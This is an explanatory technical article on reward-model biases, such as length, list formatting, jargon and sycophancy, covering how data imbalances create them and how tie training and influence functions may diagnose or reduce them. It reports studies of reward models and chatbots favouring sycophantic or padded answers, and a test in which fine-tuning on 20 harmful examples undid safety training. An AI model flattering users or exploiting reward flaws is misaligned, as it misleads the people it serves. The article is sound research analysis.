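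The implicit model's formula has a further factor that depends on whether the two answers contain the same tokens. Probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so when training makes "yes" more likely, it takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, such as "certainly". If the chance of "certainly" falls from 30% to 15%, its contribution to the score is β × ln(0.5), or −0.69β, even though it means the same as "yes". Similarly, making "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely.

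The researchers tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these pairs perfectly. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models got only about 2% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned to prefer the wrong meaning.

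Real preference data gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six base models with three seeds each, first on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and then on 1,000 maths pairs.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
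| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Neither readout is better everywhere. The implicit models were 10 points ahead when trained on chat and tested on maths and code, which the theory doesn't explain. But changing the readout, which many developers would regard as a technical detail, moved accuracy by as much as 47 points.

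Razin and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. One was that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They tested this with a puzzle in which a route through a network of points is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but didn't generate a single correct route. Two other differences between the readouts, the division by P_start and the use of hidden states from the middle of the answer, didn't explain the gap either. A third readout, which asks the language model whether the answer is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score, behaved much like the linear layer.

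None of these tests measured length bias or sycophancy. Length can directly affect the implicit score, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens and a longer answer adds more terms. It is not known whether this produces a larger length bias than a linear layer trained on the same pairs would have, but testing it would take few resources.

### Structure, size and earlier training

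Base models also differ in how much tuning they have had before reward training. To isolate this effect, Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from successive versions of one network, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same preference data. The reward model built on the raw pretrained version had an accuracy of 72.9% on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs. Accuracy rose to 84.2% with a version that AllenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, then fell to 81.6% with the version that had also been through AllenAI's preference training and 80.2% with the one that had been through reinforcement learning after that.

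In relative terms, the fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 15.5%. Swapping a Llama model for the best alternative of similar size raised it by 3% to 14%. Someone comparing two families of base model at different stages of tuning could therefore easily mistake the effect of tuning for an effect of pretraining. These figures are for accuracy, and the same stages might affect a particular flaw quite differently.

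Whether a larger base model helps depends on the flaw. The larger Qwen reward model was much less sycophantic than the smaller one, but the difference between Llama and Gemma over love and freedom grew with size.

Researchers know least about the effect of the model's structure. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all decoders with fairly similar designs, so comparing them reveals little about it. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, but it differs from them in too many other ways to help. A proper test would pretrain two networks with different structures on the same text and then train a reward model from each. Swapping the readout needs no new pretraining, and Razin and colleagues found that it has large effects, so it would make sense to add a second readout to a crossed experiment before testing structure.

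## How does a small imbalance in the data become a strong bias?

Suppose a dataset has only ten preference pairs, and labellers chose the longer answer in seven of them. Suppose also that the reward model can detect only one thing about an answer, which is whether it is the longer of the two. The model adds a weight w to the longer answer's score, and training has to find the best w. The Bradley-Terry loss over the ten pairs is

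7 × ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 3 × ln(1 + e^w)

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that the longer answer wins equals its actual share of wins, 70%. That requires e^w = 7/3, so w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The 70% prediction is correct, but the longer answer scores 0.85 higher in every pair, so the model ranks it first in all ten, including the three it lost.

The longer answer won 70% of the time in the data, but it wins 100% of the time when somebody uses the scores to choose, because picking the higher score ignores the size of the gap. If the longer answer had won only 51% of the time in the data, w would be 0.04 and the longer answer would still score higher.

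Reinforcement learning can stop short of this extreme, because developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues use a standard formula in which training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a chatbot that starts by giving the long and short answers equally often will end up giving the long one 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the long answer become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

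This can happen even if all ten labels are correct. The seven longer answers that won may each have included a step that the shorter answer left out, and the three that lost may have rambled. In that case, there are no labelling errors to fix. The model relies on length because it can't detect the missing steps.

### Tilts in real preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such imbalances in the Skywork collection of preference pairs, the training data for four reward models, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured as a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

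In a model that could detect only the one feature, these shares would give weights of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. The actual reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs. The ten pairs show that training need not have exaggerated the preference to produce this rise from 65.5%. As with the prefixes, even a small weight can determine which version scores higher when the two are otherwise nearly equal.

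Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. On average, then, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which they summarize by describing the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences.

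An imbalance in the training data explains the models' behaviour better for some features than for others. The explanation fits jargon, where the imbalance was slight and the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the counterfactual pairs. The imbalance was larger for lists, but people mostly liked lists too. Vagueness is harder to explain. Its correlation with the training labels was about the same as its correlation with human judgements of the counterfactual pairs, yet the models disagreed with those judgements more than half the time. Perhaps vague answers tend to touch on more points and the labels favour coverage. If so, counting how often vague answers win would not reveal the cause.

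### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Ten million pairs with the same 70% share would give the same weight as ten. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for unlimited data in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Some of these, which they call causal, determine how good an answer is. The rest are spurious, and changing them would never change anyone's preference. They also assume that score gaps stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic curve. The paper is mainly about DPO, but an appendix shows that the same analysis covers ordinary reward models.

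With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, their solution for a reward model reduces to a short formula. Scale both features so that the average squared gap between the two answers in a pair is 1. Then

weight on length = 2 × (L − rQ) / (1 − r²)

Here L is the chosen answer's average lead in length, Q is its average lead in quality, and r is the average product of the two gaps, which measures how closely length and quality go together. The formula contains the paper's two channels. In the first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, chosen answers are longer on average (L is not zero). In the second, correlation leakage, length gains some weight because it goes together with quality (r is not zero).

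The next table uses invented values, with Q = 0.2 and r = 0.5.

| Chosen answer's average lead in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the bottom row, chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, as they might after a developer balanced the dataset. Longer answers in this dataset tend to be better, so based on quality alone they should win more often than they do. The reward model fits this shortfall by penalising length. This may be one reason why some recent reward models score padded answers too low. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style by adding pairs with reversed labels, and it acknowledges that leakage can remain.

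The middle row is an exception to the theorem, which says that the weight on spurious features is "generically" not zero, meaning that it is zero only if the two channels cancel exactly. Exact cancellation, which Moya and colleagues treat as negligible, happens in an important case. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula and respond to quality alone, the chosen answer's average lead in length is exactly rQ when gaps are small, and the weight on length is zero. A reply in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post presenting the paper's results, therefore makes too strong a general claim when it states that spurious weights appear even if the preference data match the true quality of answers perfectly.

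The theorem is more relevant when the model can't measure quality fully, which is probably true of every real reward model and was true in one of the paper's experiments. Moya and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data and then reversed the link between the spurious features and quality. Accuracy on the reversed pairs stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The published settings add much more noise to the causal features than to one of the spurious ones, so that spurious feature was probably the better guide to quality during training, and more pairs of the same kind would not have changed that.

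### Adding ties

The paper's remedy is tie training, in which the developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features and chooses the winner of each pair at random. If the data includes the same tie labelled both ways, the average loss is 1.13 when the two scores differ by 2 and 0.69 when they are equal. Training therefore pushes the scores together, which it can do only by reducing the weight on whatever differs between the answers.

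Adding ties to the original ten pairs reduces the weight on length but doesn't make it negative. Ten ties, with five counted as wins for the longer answer, change the tally from 7:3 to 12:8 and the weight from 0.85 to 0.41. A hundred ties reduce it to 0.07. If the developer instead adds pairs that the longer answer always loses, four pairs bring the weight to zero and eight bring it to −0.45.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the second kind of repair. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before the repair, the models favoured lists about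 as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, but every added pair still pushed them further away from the feature.

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model they trained with DPO to choose between two hotels. The right choice depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with the right choice.

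| Training data | Link as in training | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details still following quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details in strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties added the same amount of data, so that can't explain the ten-point difference between them when the link was reversed.

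Ties reduce a bias but may not change how often it shows up on counterfactual pairs. A weight of 0.07 still puts the longer answer first if the two answers differ only in length. The ties help when length and quality favor different answers, as they did in the hotel test. A developer who looked only at skew rates could wrongly conclude that the ties had failed.

The method also needs someone to know that two answers are equally good. A commenter on the forum post objected that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset seemed like cheating, and asked how it would help if judges reward answers that only look good. Another commenter suggested using ties that a careful judge considers equal. The response was that this would indeed reduce the weight on features that fool only a hasty judge, but not on those that also fool a careful one. One advantage of ties over pairs aimed at one feature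 is that ties can reduce biases nobody has named, if the tied answers happen to differ in the relevant features.

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, chose the ties with the largest score gaps. On a similar hotel task with the link reversed, training on 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. How to construct reliable ties for ordinary preference data remains an open problem.

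### Does a successful repair show that the data were at fault?

If adding new preference pairs fixes a bias, that is only weak evidence that the data caused it, because new pairs can also compensate for a fault in the base model or the loss. Adding ties has the same limitation, since ties reduce the weight on a spurious feature whatever its source.

Reversing the imbalance would be more informative than removing it. The experimenter could train one reward model on data in which the longer answer wins 70% of the time and another on data in which it wins 30%. If the data alone set the weight in the one-feature model, the two weights will be +0.85 and −0.85, which average zero. If something else adds 0.3 in both cases, they will be +1.15 and −0.55, which average 0.3. A loss that doubled the effect of the data would give +1.7 and −1.7, which also average zero, so the experimenter also has to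 compare the size of the weights with ln(7/3), about 0.85. With real answers, swapping the labels would reverse quality along with length, so the experimenter would have to select different pairs instead and match the two datasets for quality.

Another option is to put a known bias into the labels and measure how much bias results. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with job recommendations in *From Constitutions to Control*. They started from preferences between two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and flipped a growing share of the preferences that went against gender stereotypes. They then fitted two kinds of reward model to the labels, a standard neural network and a rubric-based model whose score is a weighted sum of grades on written criteria. They used each reward model to select answers for fine-tuning a language model.

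With the neural reward models, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the labels became more biased. It also rose for film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric-based models, the share hardly changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but no criterion recorded which gender benefited, so the model had little way to learn the stereotype.

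This result is better evidence about causes than a repair, because the researchers knew where the bias came from. It shows that biased labels can be enough to produce a flaw. It also shows that their effect depends on the kind of reward model, which in a crossed experiment is called an interaction between labels and model. It doesn't show that the biases in public reward models came from their labels.

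### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A repair can also appear to succeed because the problem has moved. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their main example, the chatbot trained with a length penalty became overconfident and less accurate on trivia. They tried penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds each. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have noticed the shorter answers but not the new problems.

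Their explanation is that spurious features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality, so when a developer removes the reward for one, training can still raise the score through the others. A simpler explanation in this case is that the length penalty may have removed expressions of doubt directly, because they take up words, even if the reward model had no bias towards confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the overconfidence, but not which explanation is right.

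Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish between a real improvement, a substitution, and an overcorrection that makes the chatbot worse. All three can produce the same test results, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a chatbot gives after it is optimised against the repaired reward. They examined 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported the evidence needed to confirm success. They recommend testing each repair with at least two chatbots, either by further training or by picking the best of several answers, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together.

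### When an AI supplies the labels

The distinction between data and model is less clear when a language model labels the data. Gaebler and colleagues had three models rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a rubric-based reward model with 89 criteria to each set of rankings. To grade sycophancy, a language model compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

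The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's rankings therefore seem to have favoured sycophantic answers despite the instructions. But the positive weight could also come from the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, if sycophancy accompanies something else that Gemma's rankings favoured and the other 88 criteria measure badly. Each language model also wrote and graded the answers it ranked, so the differences between the three may not come from the rankings alone.

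If Gemma's labels do favour sycophancy, replacing them would remove the resulting flaw, so a crossed experiment would attribute it to the data. But the bias in the labels would have come from Gemma's pretraining and tuning. Reward models built on quite different base models could all learn it from the same labels, so the shared flaw would not be evidence about their own pretraining.

Gaebler and colleagues reduced the sycophancy without changing any labels. They increased the reward's penalty for sycophancy and fine-tuned each language model on the answers that scored highest. The models' ratings of poems and mathematical solutions then depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike them. The improvement extended to written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

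## Can influence functions find the training examples responsible?

A developer who suspects that preference data caused a length bias will want to know which pairs to inspect. The direct way is to remove each pair in turn, retrain the reward model and measure how much the bias changes, but a dataset of 15,000 pairs would require 15,000 training runs. Data attribution methods estimate the effect of such removals without retraining. The best known is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fitted model. Koh and Liang introduced it to modern machine learning in 2017.

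### Removing a pair on paper

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. Suppose we give example k a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε × L_k(θ)

where L_k is the loss on that example. The best weights now depend on ε, so call them θ(ε). At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, which means that

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇L_k(θ(ε)) = 0

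The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of a loss with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L_k = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_k

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep any one example from shifting the weights far. To remove example k, we set ε to −1/N, which cancels its share of the average. The predicted change in the weights is therefore H⁻¹ ∇L_k / N.

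We can check this on the ten preference pairs from the previous section. The longer answer won seven of them, and training gave the model's only weight, w, a value of 0.85, which predicts a 70% chance that the longer answer wins. At this weight, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is −0.3 for a pair the longer answer won and +0.7 for a pair it lost. H, the second derivative of the loss, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

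| Pair removed | Predicted change in w | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | −0.3 / (10 × 0.21) = −0.143 | ln(6/3) − ln(7/3) = −0.154 |
| Shorter answer chosen | +0.7 / (10 × 0.21) = +0.333 | ln(7/2) − ln(7/3) = +0.405 |

Both predictions have the right sign, but they fall short by 7% and 18%. The influence function approximates the change in w as a straight line as a pair's weight falls to zero, but the true path curves. The error grows when several pairs are removed at once. The predictions for four pairs with a longer winner add up to −0.57, but removing them leaves three pairs with a longer winner and three with a shorter one, so w actually falls by 0.85, to zero.

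All seven pairs with a longer winner get the same score because the model can't distinguish them. If all seven labels are correct, a developer who removed four of these pairs would eliminate the bias by discarding correct labels.

### From a weight to a measured flaw

A real reward model has no single weight for length, so researchers usually measure influence on the loss over a validation set, V, a separate collection of preference pairs chosen for the purpose. By the chain rule,

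influence of example k on V = −∇V · H⁻¹ ∇L_k

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises the validation loss, so the example is harmful as measured on the validation set. Suppose the validation set is one pair in which the shorter answer is correct. Influence functions estimate that removing a training pair in which the longer answer won would lower the validation loss by 0.10 (retraining gives 0.11), and that removing one in which the shorter answer won would raise it by 0.23 (retraining gives 0.30).

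If the longer answer wins the validation pair, every influence score changes sign, and the training pairs that looked harmful now look helpful. If the longer answer wins a share v of the validation pairs, the slope of the average validation loss is 0.7 − v. When v is 0.7, the slope and every influence score are zero, although the bias is as strong as before. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data, as is usual, can therefore hide the imbalance the developer is looking for.

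### Finding flipped labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find biased labels planted in a reward model's training data. To plant a length bias, they took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and made every label in a fifth of them favour the longer answer. Many already did, so this flipped only 6.56% of the labels in the whole set. For sycophancy, they took another 15,000 pairs, had two language models rate how sycophantic each answer was, and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. They then trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss.

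Even with LoRA, each reward model had about 42 million trainable weights, so its Hessian would have around 1.8 quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues avoided computing it with an approximation called DataInf, which treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, each built from the gradient of one training pair plus a small constant for stability. The exact calculation would invert this average, but DataInf averages the inverses, which gives a different result (the average of 1/1 and 1/4 is 0.625, but 1 divided by the average of 1 and 4 is 0.4). The advantage is that a short formula gives the inverse of each simple matrix, and the whole calculation reduces to dot products between gradients.

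Storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes, so Min and colleagues compressed them. They shuffled the entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by 1 or -1 at random, divided the entries into 65,536 bins and added up each bin. Dot products between the compressed gradients stay close to those between the full gradients. Compression cut storage to 24.4 gigabytes and made the calculation about 2.5 times faster, and detection was about as good as with the full gradients.

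To find the flipped length labels, they measured influence on 2,629 validation pairs in which the shorter answer had won. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won. They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random flipped pair has a higher influence score than a random unflipped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best other method, which used the reward model's confidence in each label, reached 0.616 and 0.585.

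Despite these scores, someone checking the flagged labels by hand would find that most of them were not flipped. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the flipped length labels also flagged 34% of the unflipped ones. In a set of 15,000, that is about 4,700 false alarms and 790 flipped labels. For sycophancy, it would be about 7,300 false alarms and 500 flipped labels.

Some of those false alarms may have been real mistakes by the original labellers. To check, Min and colleagues trained on the original, unflipped labels and took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores on the validation pairs in which the shorter answer won. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the answers without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label on 47 of the 100 flagged pairs, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. With the sycophancy validation set, the figures were 55 and 33.

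This is the most useful result in the study because nobody planted these errors. It shows that the flagged pairs contain many bad labels, though 38 of the 100 in the length test were correct and another 15 were ties. It is weaker evidence that a preference for longer answers caused the errors. The validation set favours short answers, so the longer answer was probably the preferred one in nearly all the flagged pairs. It would have been fairer to compare them with 100 random pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

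### What happened after relabelling

Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the corrupted datasets and retrained the reward model. When they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had corrupted, the most they tried, its accuracy on validation pairs where the shorter response was preferred rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% it reached with the original labels. They suggest that flipping the labels also removed biases already in Anthropic's data.

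The rest of the validation set suggests that the relabelling shifted the model's preference from long answers towards short ones without making it much more accurate. On pairs where the longer answer was the winner, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall accuracy of about 47% before the relabelling, 49% after it and 49% with the original labels, so none of these reward models did better than guessing. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels, although the test had only 321 pairs.

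Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed pairs instead of relabelling them. They trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, dropped the 10% with the most harmful influence scores and trained again. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. They also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of two gradients. It was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. When they removed the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful, the reward model's accuracy fell to chance.

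### How much depends on the validation set

When Min and colleagues replaced their validation pairs with pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, far below chance, so the flipped pairs mostly ranked among the most helpful. The ten-pair example predicts this reversal, because changing the winner of the validation pair changes the sign of every score.

The validation pairs also need to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues repeated the length test with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, again choosing pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The smaller set size can't explain the drop, since about 50 of Anthropic's own pairs had been enough for nearly full performance. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, from single keywords to long instructions, and a newer language model wrote its answers.

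A developer must therefore know which flaw to look for and have a few dozen reliable examples of the right preference, in much the same style as the training data. Counterfactual pairs could supply these examples, but their rewritten answers may differ from the training data about as much as HelpSteer2's did.

### What the influence function estimates in a neural network

In the ten-pair example, the only source of error is the straight-line assumption. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, describe four others that arise in neural networks:

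- Retraining starts again from the beginning, while the influence function describes a small move away from the finished weights. A network's loss has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
- The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to it, called damping. This has the same effect as penalising any move away from the finished weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so further training would change the weights even with every example still in place.
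- The software finds only an approximate solution to the equations that involve the Hessian.

One study measured each source of mismatch between influence estimates and retraining separately, by deleting 20 training examples one at a time on several kinds of network. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch, and the straight-line assumption and the approximate solution for much less. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.22 with the results of continuing training from the finished weights without the example. These correlations are rough because they rest on only 20 deletions.

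The estimates did match another quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, with a correlation of 0.98. To compute it, they start from the finished network and adjust its weights so that it does worse on the deleted example, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving the weights far. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for language models.

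Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and that this quantity is still good enough for finding mislabelled examples. Min's human check supports the second conclusion. The quantity is less helpful for finding the cause of a flaw. Saying that some pairs caused a length bias is a claim about a reward model that never trained on them. A finished model may respond quite differently when it is pushed slightly away from those pairs, especially if training on other pairs would have produced the same preference.

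### Failures in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, which was enough to undo the models' safety training. They then measured how often the training example rated most influential on a harmful answer was one of the 20. DataInf succeeded 92.5% of the time with both models when half of the examples were harmful, but only 7.3% of the time with Llama and 10.0% with Mistral when 8% were. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar hidden states, succeeded 97.7% and 96.0% of the time.

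This is worrying for the reward model results, because Min and colleagues also used DataInf and flipped a similar share of the labels. Averaging over many validation pairs may have helped, since the gradient from a single answer is noisy.

However, the test assumes that the harmful examples were the most influential, and comparing hidden states can pick out examples with similar content even if they weren't. Li and colleagues partly checked this by fine-tuning models on only the examples each method selected. On two of three tasks, the examples with similar hidden states gave better results than those with high influence scores, and on the third all the methods did about equally well.

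The paper offers three explanations for the failures. First, damping can outweigh the Hessian in a large model, leaving little more than gradient similarity. Second, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged, and the influence scores were unstable during fine-tuning. Third, changes in the weights need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful examples moved the weights the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmless ones, but harmful requests then succeeded 91% of the time after the harmful examples and 0.5% after the harmless ones.

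The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is the least convincing. The formula for influence on a validation loss multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of that loss, so it accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size. Direction matters because two changes of equal size can have completely different effects on behaviour.

### Tests against retraining

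The standard test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and measure some output, such as the loss on a test example. They also predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran the test with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model.

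| Method | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. It saves the state of training as it goes, then works backwards from the final measurement, computing at each step how a little more weight on each example would have changed the result. Adding up these contributions gives the exact derivative for that run. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, the score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, while the older methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. The score drops when more of the data is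 removed, because the prediction is still linear.

Part of the advantage comes from an easier kind of variation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so nothing differs between runs except the examples removed. With random seeds, the same subset gives a different model each time, and no method can predict that part. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much such noise lowers an ordinary correlation:

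measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of retrainings per subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier, λ was estimated at 3.43, so with five retrainings per subset, seed noise would lower a perfect correlation of 1 to 0.77. For GPT-2 on text similar to that in the table, λ was only 0.39. Noise of this size would lower a correlation by just 15% even with one retraining per subset, so it can't explain why EK-FAC scored 0.26.

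MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and needs a separate calculation for each measurement. A known flaw may need only one calculation, because it can be measured with a single number, such as the average amount by which padded answers outscore concise ones across a thousand counterfactual pairs. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on image classifiers and language models, but it should also work on a reward model trained with a smooth loss. If the flaw varies between seeds, the developer would have to repeat the calculation for several runs and average the results.

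Methods that need less compute may still find useful examples even when they rank random subsets badly. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts. No method was best at every task, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. An example that strongly influences length bias may therefore not look biased.

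### When many examples teach the same thing

In the ten-pair dataset, removing one pair with a longer winner changes w by about 0.15. In a dataset of ten million pairs with the same proportions, it would change w by about 0.00000015. Each pair has a negligible effect, but together the pairs produce the same bias as in the ten-pair dataset. This is probably normal for length bias, since the preference for longer answers is spread across whole datasets.

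*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that if many sentences teach a language model the same thing, removing one may have no measurable effect, and a method that scores sentences separately may miss the group. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirmed that redundancy is a problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so that the right training documents were known. Every method got worse at finding the right documents when a fact was repeated in several of them. Adding up individual scores can't fully fix this, because two training sets can have identical individual scores but different joint effects (*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, 2026).

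Sometimes the scores reveal a pattern across many pairs. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a novice who judged answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The novice weighted these poorly, for example rewarding verbosity where the expert penalised it. They trained a reward model on the novice's 8,218 labels and measured each pair's influence on 432 validation pairs labelled by the expert. They then split the training pairs into a more harmful and a more helpful half and fitted a simple classifier to separate the halves by the four qualities. The classifier's weights were much closer to the expert's than the novice's were, and using them instead of the novice's raised agreement with the expert from 73% to about 89%.

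When a flaw is spread over thousands of labels, this is a better use of influence scores than reading the hundred highest-scoring pairs. But it worked because the four qualities were already known and explained every label exactly, which never happens with real labellers.

### What the calculation holds fixed

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer knew the exact effect of removing each pair, that would not show that the data caused the flaw. Ilyas and Engstrom's notation makes the reason explicit. They define a "learning algorithm" that turns a weighting of the examples into a trained model. The algorithm includes the network, the optimiser, the training settings and the starting weights, all of which stay fixed while the weights on the examples vary.

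The ten pairs show what this leaves out. Replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one that halves the score gap before applying the same formula:

ln(1 + e^(−gap/2))

Training then has to double the gap to reach the same 70% prediction, so w rises from 0.85 to 1.69. Going back to the ordinary loss would remove half of the weight on length, so by the counterfactual test the loss is responsible for half of it. The influence scores also double, to −0.286 for removing a pair with a longer winner and +0.667 for removing one with a shorter winner. The ranking stays the same, so nothing in the list of pairs indicates that the loss has changed.

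A list with strong scores at the top doesn't mean much in itself either. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes of the individual losses cancel, so the predicted effects of removing each pair add up to zero. Here they are 7 × (−0.143) + 3 × 0.333 = 0. Unless every score is zero, some pairs must appear to increase the flaw and others to reduce it, whatever the flaw's origin. This holds even if the base model is at fault, because its pretraining text is not scored.

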